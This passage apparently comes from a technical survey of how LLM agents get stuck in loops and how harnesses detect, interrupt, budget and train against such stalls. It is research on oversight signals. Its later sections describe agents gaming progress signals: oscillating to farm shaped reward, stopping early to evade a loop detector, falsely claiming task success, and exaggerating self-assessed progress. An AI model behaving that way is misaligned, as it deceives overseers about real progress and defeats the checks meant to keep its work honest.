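In the MapReader results, the method that suppressed loops better also failed more tasks, so an operator can't judge progress by the reduction in repetition alone. Jev alone took 5,462 actions beyond the repetition limit. Replacing repeats with Jev's next choice reduced this to 42, but the agent still failed 38 of its 100 tasks. With DeepSeek's help, there were 282 such actions and only 3 failures.

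Occasional help was also cheaper than using a language model throughout. Across seven language models, it reduced the average cost per task by 71% on ALFWorld, 31% on MapReader and 46% in the cooking game. On ALFWorld, Jev with DeepSeek's help cost no more than Jev alone, probably because runs that would have wandered until the limit now ended sooner.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the timing of help matters. They let the language model GLM-5.3 take over at random, about as often as it did after alarms. Success on MapReader was 74% with random help, compared with 99% with help after an alarm. In the cooking game it was 75%, compared with 86%. The alarm therefore seems to go off when help is more useful. But random help lasted one action and help after an alarm could last two, so some of the difference may come from having two actions in a row.

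Help can also come too late. In the cooking game, a single mistake can destroy an ingredient that the recipe needs. GPT-6-Astra completed all 100 games on its own, but only 83 when it helped Jev after alarms. In all 17 failures, Jev had made an irreversible mistake. Yu and colleagues conclude that preventing such mistakes requires a signal before the action, which a repetition detector can't give.

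### Replacing the next action

If no stronger model is available, a harness can ask the same model for several possible actions and discard those that would continue the loop. Lee and Choi's main method, also called CANDID, does this in two stages. A rule first compares the proposed action with the last few, looking for patterns such as a third click near the same place, the same text typed a third time, or a repeating cycle of two to four actions. If the rule finds one, the agent's own model looks at the screen and the recent steps and judges whether the agent is stuck. The harness doesn't tell the model what the rule found, to avoid influencing its answer.

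If the model confirms the stall, it generates four possible actions. The harness removes duplicates and any action that matches the loop, and the model chooses from the rest. In one run, the agent kept pressing the paste shortcut although the clipboard was empty. One alternative was to type the web address directly.

CANDID raised a 30-billion-parameter model's success rate from 35.3% to 38.8%. This version also made it harder for the agent to declare a task finished, so the gain can't be attributed to the loop check alone. With only the loop check, an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 32.8% to 34.8%. That is a small gain, since success rates varied by about one percentage point between repetitions of the same test.

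Breaking a loop often left the task unsolved. With the larger model, the harness replaced at least one action in 174 tasks, and only 26 of those succeeded. These tasks were already difficult, so the low success rate doesn't mean that the replacements were bad. But when Lee and Choi tested the loop check without the stricter rule for finishing, some failures changed from endless repetition to false claims of success. The loop check can also miss longer loops.

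Random changes can break loops too. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, studied this with a simulated version of a mechanical puzzle in which four moving parts block one another. GPT-4o had 20 moves to free one of the parts. After each move, there was a set probability that it received a false report, which stated the opposite of what the move had done. It solved the puzzle in 23.3% of runs without false reports. The success rate was about 2.85 times as high when 40% of reports were false, but fell again when false reports became more frequent.

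Loops followed the opposite pattern. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop when a sequence of at least three moves occurred more than once in a run. Loops were about 26% less likely with 40% false reports than with none. This is only an association, from 30 runs at each noise level. False reports may have made the agent try more varied moves, which can solve a four-part puzzle by luck. Zenkri and Brock caution that the gain doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning.

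The result probably doesn't carry over to tasks with many more possible actions. In Seah and colleagues' Intercode challenges, Model E made about 142% more different tool calls when the temperature was raised from 0.55 to 1.15, but its average score fell by about 39%. Nearly any new move may be worth trying in a small puzzle, whereas most of the commands one could type in a hacking challenge are useless.

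### False alarms, missed stalls and spending caps

Whether an alarm is accurate enough depends on the cost of acting on it. Let *q* be the share of alarms that come from runs that would fail if left alone. Ending such a run saves an amount *S*. Ending a run that would have succeeded loses the value *V* of the finished job. Ending every run that raises an alarm pays off on average only if *qS* is greater than (1 − *q*)*V*, or

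$$q>\frac{V}{V+S}.$$

Suppose a finished repair is worth $20 and ending a run saves $1. For stopping at an alarm to pay off, more than 20/21 of the alarms, or about 95.2%, have to come from runs that would fail. In Jev's runs, the share was 68% on ALFWorld, 86% in the cooking game and 95.3% on MapReader, so only the MapReader alarm would have exceeded the threshold, by a narrow margin. Among *TokenEconomizer*'s coding runs with a repeated error, the share was only 20%. Stopping at the first repeated error would have paid off there only if it saved more than four times the value of a finished job.

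Calling for help requires far less accuracy. If help costs 5 cents and rescues half of the runs that would otherwise fail, it pays off when *q* × ½ × $20 exceeds $0.05, so only one alarm in 200 has to come from a run that would otherwise fail. This assumes that help doesn't harm healthy runs.

That assumption doesn't always hold. When Lee and Choi made their rule trigger after two similar actions instead of three, the smaller model's success fell from 34.8% to 33.0%, almost the same as without the loop check. They suggest that the stricter rule interrupted useful repetition. Yu and colleagues also tried an earlier trigger, calling for help before the second repetition of an action rather than the third. Their agent solved 53 of 60 tasks either way, although the earlier trigger needed 21% more requests to the language model. Success probably didn't fall because the help came from a stronger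 model, which can usually choose a good action even when the agent didn't need help. CANDID instead replaces the agent's first choice with another from the same model.

Waiting longer wasn't better either. When Yu and colleagues allowed one more repetition before calling for help, the agent solved only 47 of the 60 tasks and needed 17% more requests than at the standard setting. A late alarm can increase the number of requests because the agent may need more help to recover. But with only 20 tasks in each environment, the best setting could easily differ elsewhere.

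Some stalls leave nothing for the detector to match, whatever its threshold, so operators also set a fixed limit on tokens, time or money. Such a limit is hard to set well because one that suits one model can cut off productive work by its successor. In Seah and colleagues' tests, Model E used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, and doubling the limit hardly improved its success. But when McFadyen and colleagues tested newer models on FrontierMath, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved success by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On TerminalBench, all six of their models were still improving at 10 million tokens.

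Runs that raise no alarm still need a limit. In McFadyen and colleagues' TerminalBench tests without feedback, 34.5% of runs never triggered the repetition guard and ended only when the agent had used all 10 million of its tokens.

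## What happens when a progress signal is used for training

Training an agent on the signal behind a stall alarm can turn rare gaming of that signal into normal behaviour, because training changes the agent itself. An operator who responds to the alarm changes only one run.

### How selection breaks a good signal

Suppose that of every 100 runs an agent makes, 40 succeed and score 10 on some progress signal, 59 fail and score 4, and one scores 50 without advancing the task. The signal works well for monitoring, since 40 of the 41 runs that score at least 10 are successes. Now suppose that each round of training multiplies the share of each of these three kinds of run by its score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

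| Rounds of training | Succeeds | Fails | Games the signal | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 59% | 1% | 6.9 |
| 1 | 58% | 34% | 7% | 10.9 |
| 2 | 54% | 13% | 34% | 22.7 |
| 3 | 24% | 2% | 74% | 39.5 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.2% | 94% | 47.5 |

The average score rises in every round, but success peaks after the first round and then collapses. A developer who checked success only after the first round would conclude that the signal was a good training target. Real training methods are less crude, but they also strengthen any behavior that scores well, even if it was rare at first. For example, EELMA's empowerment estimates may rise when an agent calls tools that don't exist, so training on those estimates could make an occasional mistake common.

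### A reward for every step towards a target

A behaviour can also earn more reward by never finishing the task. Suppose the target on the 5×5 grid is (4,4), and an agent earns 1 for each step that brings it closer and nothing for a step away. Direct earns 8 by the time it arrives. Oscillator earns 1 on every other step, so it has only 4 after eight steps. But it passes Direct's total on its seventeenth step, when it reaches 9, and it can keep earning for as long as it keeps moving.

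Most training methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. This limits Oscillator's total, but Oscillator still scores higher than Direct. With $\gamma = 0.99$, Direct's steps total 7.7, while endless oscillation totals $1/(1 - \gamma^2)$, or about 50. Even with an extra reward of 10 for arriving, Direct's total is only 17.

Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their description, which Klassen quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). Part of every circle leads towards the goal,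 so each lap earned a reward.

### Potential-based shaping

The obvious repair is to charge the agent for steps away from the target. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how large the charge has to be. They assign each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which could be minus the distance to the target. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives its usual task reward plus

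$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over *T* steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots+\big[\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Without discounting (*γ* = 1), a loop that returns to its starting state earns Φ(*s*₀) − Φ(*s*₀) = 0. An agent that steps towards the target and then back loses on the second step exactly what it earned on the first.

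With discounting, a loop can earn a little extra reward, but this doesn't change which policy is best. If Φ is minus the distance, it is −8 at (0,0), and Oscillator's first two steps earn (0.99² − 1) × (−8), or about 0.16. As the run gets longer, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, so the total extra reward over an endless run is −Φ(*s*₀). This is 8 for every agent that starts at (0,0), including Oscillator and Direct, so every policy's total rises by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

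The result holds only if Φ is a fixed function of the state and its values are bounded. The state must therefore include everything the potential depends on. If runs end, the final state's potential must also count as zero, because otherwise the total depends on where the agent stops. For example, if training cuts both grid runs off after eight steps without discounting, Direct has gained 8 and Oscillator 0. To satisfy the theorem, the training program would have to add 8 to Oscillator's total at the end.

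That reward looks perverse, but it illustrates the theorem. A potential-based reward doesn't favor one policy over another, so an agent that trains on it alone has no reason to choose Direct over Oscillator. Such a reward can help an agent learn a task that already has a reward, but it can't replace the task reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best.

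The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Φ is a good guide. Many learning methods keep *Q-values*, estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential-based reward leads to the same updates as using the potential to set the initial Q-values. Φ is therefore a first guess about which states are valuable. In a maze where a dead end lies close to the goal, a potential based on distance makes the agent overestimate the dead end at first. The best policy doesn't change, but the agent may take longer to find it than it would have without the added reward.

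### Rewards that depend on history

Novelty can't be a potential in this sense, because the same state is new on the first visit and familiar on the second. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) avoid this problem by modeling learning as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the state includes the agent's entire experience since the start of training. If *h* is the history before a step and *h′* the history after it, the extra reward is $\gamma\phi(h')-\phi(h)$, and the intermediate terms in the sum cancel as before.

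In *meta-learning*, where training searches for a good learning method instead of a good policy, they proved that every reward of this form leaves the best method unchanged. For ordinary training, the guarantee also requires that the potential have an upper limit and never fall.

Let *φ* be the number of different cells the agent has entered since training began. On the 5×5 grid, *φ* starts at 1 and can rise only to 25. Once the agent has entered every cell, the extra reward is the same whatever it does. More generally, if *φ* never falls and has an upper limit, then for any small amount *ε*, it eventually has less than *ε* left to rise. From then on, no policy can gain more than *ε* from it, so the policy with the highest combined reward is within *ε* of the best on the task. The proof assumes that all runs have the same length. If a run ends early, the agent must receive the extra rewards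 for the missing steps at the end.

| Potential or reward | Safe in ordinary training? |
|---|---|
| Number of different states visited since training began, if limited | Yes |
| Largest displacement reached so far, in a bounded space | Yes |
| Best accuracy so far at predicting a fixed set of events | Yes |
| Error in predicting the latest observation | Not as it stands |
| Entropy of recent actions | Not as it stands |

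Prediction error and entropy fail because they can rise and fall indefinitely. Lidayan and colleagues show the difference in a task with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 whenever the agent pulls it. An agent with a potential based on the number of different levers it had tried explored more than an agent without any extra reward, and still learnt to pull the rewarded lever every time. An agent with an entropy reward kept switching between the rewarded lever and useless ones, because switching gave it more total reward.

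Their Mountain Car experiment tests displacement as a progress signal. A car sits in a valley and loses 1 point per step until it reaches a flag on one slope. Its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it has to build momentum by rolling up the opposite slope first. When the researchers rewarded current displacement from the bottom of the valley, the agent got further up the slopes early in training but then learnt to avoid the flag, because reaching it ended the reward. Using displacement as a potential Φ(*s*) removed this incentive but didn't speed up learning, perhaps because the car lost the reward each time it rolled back. Using the largest displacement so far, smoothed over training, helped the agent reach the flag sooner without teaching it to avoid it.

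Measuring learning progress against the best accuracy so far also means that an agent earns nothing for relearning something it forgot, because it only returns to an accuracy it had already reached. Random images don't help it exceed its best accuracy either, which protects this version against the noisy-TV problem.

For a language-model agent, the upper limit is the hard condition to meet. A coding agent can keep creating new files, so the number of states it could visit has no practical limit, and the reward may never become harmless. A count that restarts with each run isn't covered at all because it falls back to zero, so it could reward the agent for wandering in every run, however long training lasts.

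### Training an agent on its own loops

*DeLoop*, released in October 2026, tests the effect of training a language model against a loop detector that flags only exact repeats of a call and its result. Its main tests use CodeGym, a collection of programming problems in which an agent calls tools and then submits an answer. The agent, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, looped in 29.0% of its runs when it could see its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness summarised older steps once the history exceeded 4,096 tokens.

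Missing records explain part of the increase. At 300 points in such runs, the researchers either kept or deleted the record of the last completed call and asked the model for its next action. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

The training data come from the agent's own runs. For each looping action, the method finds the first later action in the same run that is neither a loop nor the same call. It then pairs the two as a bad and a good response to the situation just before the loop. If the agent never escapes from a loop, there is no pair. In one run, the agent had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same one each time, because it had never marked that server as visited. The repeated search became the bad response, and the later action that marked the server became the good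 one.

No part of this uses task success, and 82.6% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B came from runs that failed. The model then trains on 8,000 pairs by *direct preference optimisation*, which minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right).$$

Here *x* is the situation, $y^{+}$ is the good response and $y^{-}$ is the bad one. The model in training is *π*, and the original model is $\pi_0$. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the model responds to the pairs. The loss falls when the good response gains probability relative to the bad one.

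The table compares models before and after training on pairs from their own runs, with summaries in use throughout.

| Model | Runs with a loop | Task success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
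| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

Judged by its loop rate, Qwen3-8B improved ninefold with training, but it solved hardly any more tasks. It did solve them in about a third of the steps. Success rates rose more for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. Summaries had lowered each model's success rate by about 9 percentage points, and training recovered about 7 of those points.

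Several controls show that the pairs matter. When the researchers kept the bad responses but replaced each good one with the good response from another pair, 36.1% of runs still looped. When they used a random earlier action as the good response, 41.9% looped. Training the model only to imitate the good responses gave a loop rate of 37.7%. On a separate set of 128 tasks, training on random pairs of actions from the agent's runs gave a loop rate of 69.5%, slightly worse than the untrained model's 66.1%.

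Blocking repeated calls didn't make Qwen3-8B attempt them less often. When a harness refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, the model still proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block. After training, it did so in 13.6%.

### Fewer loops or less activity?

A run of five steps has fewer chances to loop than a run of fifteen, so shorter runs could explain much of the drop. *DeLoop* checks this by comparing steps at similar positions and runs of similar length. Among steps 10 to 14, the share that looped fell from 32.8% to 7.0%. The share of runs with a loop fell from 33.2% to 13.1% among runs of 6 to 10 steps, and from 69.1% to 29.2% among runs of 11 to 20 steps. Within each of these length groups, the share fell by a factor of about 2.5, compared with more than 9 for all runs together. Shorter runs therefore explain much, but not all, of the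 overall drop. The comparison isn't perfect, because the tasks that still take the trained model more than ten steps may be unusually hard.

The model's choices when it is about to loop also suggest less activity. The researchers stopped 250 runs just before a looping action and recorded what each version did next.

| Next action | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the looping action | 15.6% | 6.0% |
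| Takes the recorded way out | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Submits an answer and stops | 3.6% | 24.0% |
| Does something else | 45.2% | 33.2% |
| Gives an unreadable response | 14.8% | 17.6% |

Training made the model much more likely to stop, but it did not make the recorded way out more common. The increase in stopping was twice as large as the fall in looping. This is consistent with the training logs, where the looping actions became far less probable and the good responses became slightly less probable too. Both can happen under this loss as long as the gap between them widens.

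Stopping early can be the right choice. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained model submitted its answer within four steps on average. It was right in 30.1% of runs on these tasks, after an average of 2.7 steps. The untrained model was right equally often but took an average of 13.0 steps, though the uncertainty allows a difference in accuracy of about 6 percentage points either way.

A short proof in the paper shows why less activity is such an easy way to avoid loops. Suppose that after a summary the agent can't tell which actions it has already taken, so each action has a probability of at least *δ* of being a loop. If it takes *W* actions, it can expect at least *δW* loops. To keep the expected number below *ε*, it must satisfy

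$$W\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

If each action carries a 10% risk of a loop and the limit is 0.2 loops per task, the agent can take only two actions. It can take more only by getting better at recognising repeats.

Some training settings produced agents close to this extreme. With a higher learning rate, Qwen3-8B looped in only 0.7% of runs, the lowest rate in the study, because it took only 1.6 steps on average. It solved 19.3% of the tasks, down from 25.1% before training.

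The detector also misses near-repeats, so the trained model might have replaced exact loops with slight variations. The researchers counted several kinds of repetition as a share of all actions.

| Kind of action | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Same call, same result | 24.8% | 2.3% |
| Same tool with other arguments, where the result is identical or the change is small | 34.3% | 19.0% |
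| Different call, but a result already in the context | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| Same call, new result | 10.7% | 5.9% |

All four kinds of repeat became less common, so the model didn't simply switch to near-repeats. But near-repeats fell much less than exact repeats and are now eight times as common as them. That isn't necessarily bad, since near-repeats were more frequent in successful runs with the full history.

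The last row includes productive repetition, such as checking a state again after changing it. The researchers also tested 80 points where repeating a call was reasonable because it had returned something different before. The untrained model repeated the call in 51.7% of samples and the trained one in 36.1%, so training against loops also suppressed some useful checks.

### Rewarding self-assessed improvement

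A model's own report is an even riskier training target, because the agent could earn more by describing its work more favourably. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, use one with several safeguards. After each run, the agent reviews what it did and estimates the fraction *p* of the subtasks it completed. It also predicts whether it succeeded and writes down a lesson for later runs. The extra reward for the run is

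$$R=\max(0,\;p-b),$$

where *b* is the highest success rate that any earlier group of attempts at the same task achieved. This is added to the task reward. Suppose the best earlier group solved the task in two of eight attempts, so *b* is 0.25. A failed run that the agent rates at 0.6 earns 0.35, and one that it rates at 0.2 earns nothing.

The baseline *b* comes from real outcomes, so the agent can't change it with words. It also caps the benefit of exaggeration at 1 − *b*, which falls to zero when the agent solves the task in every attempt of a group. But on an unsolved task, *b* is 0 and a failed run rated at 1 gets the full bonus. The protection is therefore weakest on the hardest tasks, where the agent has the least evidence of what progress looks like.

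Another limit is that the reward reinforces the actions in the run, not the words of the review, so a generous rating doesn't directly teach the model to write generous ratings. The agent could still learn to act in ways that raise its own reviewer's ratings, such as narrating its work more confidently.

Zhang and colleagues also try to keep the review accurate. In one version, the reviewer sees whether the run succeeded, along with an earlier run that had the opposite outcome. In the other, the model also trains on its reviews, and earns a reward equal to the task reward if it correctly predicts success or failure. This reward depends on whether the prediction is correct, but not on the estimate *p*. If failed runs have a task reward of zero, correctly predicting failure also earns no reward, so a model that always predicts success would get the maximum reward.

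A separate test of the progress reward used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy a product that matches a description. Training on task success alone produced a 74.7% success rate. Adding the self-assessed reward raised this to 79.7%, while a version that replaced the self-assessment *p* with actual success or failure reached 75.0%. The self-assessment therefore seems to have added useful information about partial progress, although each figure averages only three training runs, which varied by about 3 points.

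Without training, the reviewer became steadily less accurate as the agent improved, even though it knew the outcome, while a reviewer that was trained stayed accurate. A signal validated on an early version of an agent can thus get worse without any deliberate exaggeration, because the agent's later runs differ from the ones used to validate it.

### Testing the defences

One common proposal is to train on one signal and keep another for monitoring. This helps because training doesn't directly reward gaming the second signal. For this reason, task success and near-repeats were more informative than the loop rate in *DeLoop*. But training can distort a signal that it never uses. *DeLoop* also trained Qwen3-8B to imitate successful runs, without using the loop detector. The loop rate fell from 57.3% to 42.7%, but success also fell, from 25.1% to 21.3%. The fall in success could be chance, but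 there is no sign of the improvement that the lower loop rate would suggest. Developers can also select on a monitoring signal without training on it, by repeatedly discarding the versions that score badly on it.

Combining signals works only if they fail on different behaviour. Loop rate and number of steps measure wasted effort in different ways, but the agent that stopped after 1.6 steps does extremely well on both. Adding the number of different states visited would help, because that agent would score badly on it. The three signals together could still favour an agent that opens one irrelevant file after another.

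Even combining signals with unrelated weaknesses may only delay gaming. Suppose one run in 20 exploits a given signal and, by coincidence, one run in 400 exploits two. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the highest-scoring behaviour by five, most runs will be gaming after two rounds with one signal, or after four rounds with both. The combination prevents gaming permanently only if no behaviour within the agent's reach exploits both signals. If the signals are used only for monitoring, a false result in one run out of 400 may be acceptable.

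Auditing against task success is the most direct defence against gaming, because gaming raises the progress signal without a matching rise in success. The audit requires a fairly large set of tasks with known goals, which the agent should not train on. With 300 tasks per version and a success rate near 25%, a gap of at least 5 percentage points between two versions would appear by chance about one time in six if the results were independent. Detecting a real fall from 25% to 20% four times out of five would take about 1,100 tasks per version. The audit also has to continue throughout training, because in the example with three kinds of run, a single check after the first round would have given the wrong answer.

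The audited tasks may differ from the ones the agent meets later. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on loops from several environments improved from 25.1% to 30.3% on CodeGym. On AppWorld, its loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but its success rate also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments, the share of runs with loops fell from 96.5% to 83.5%, and the success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. These drops in success are small and start from low rates, but an audit on CodeGym alone would not have shown them.
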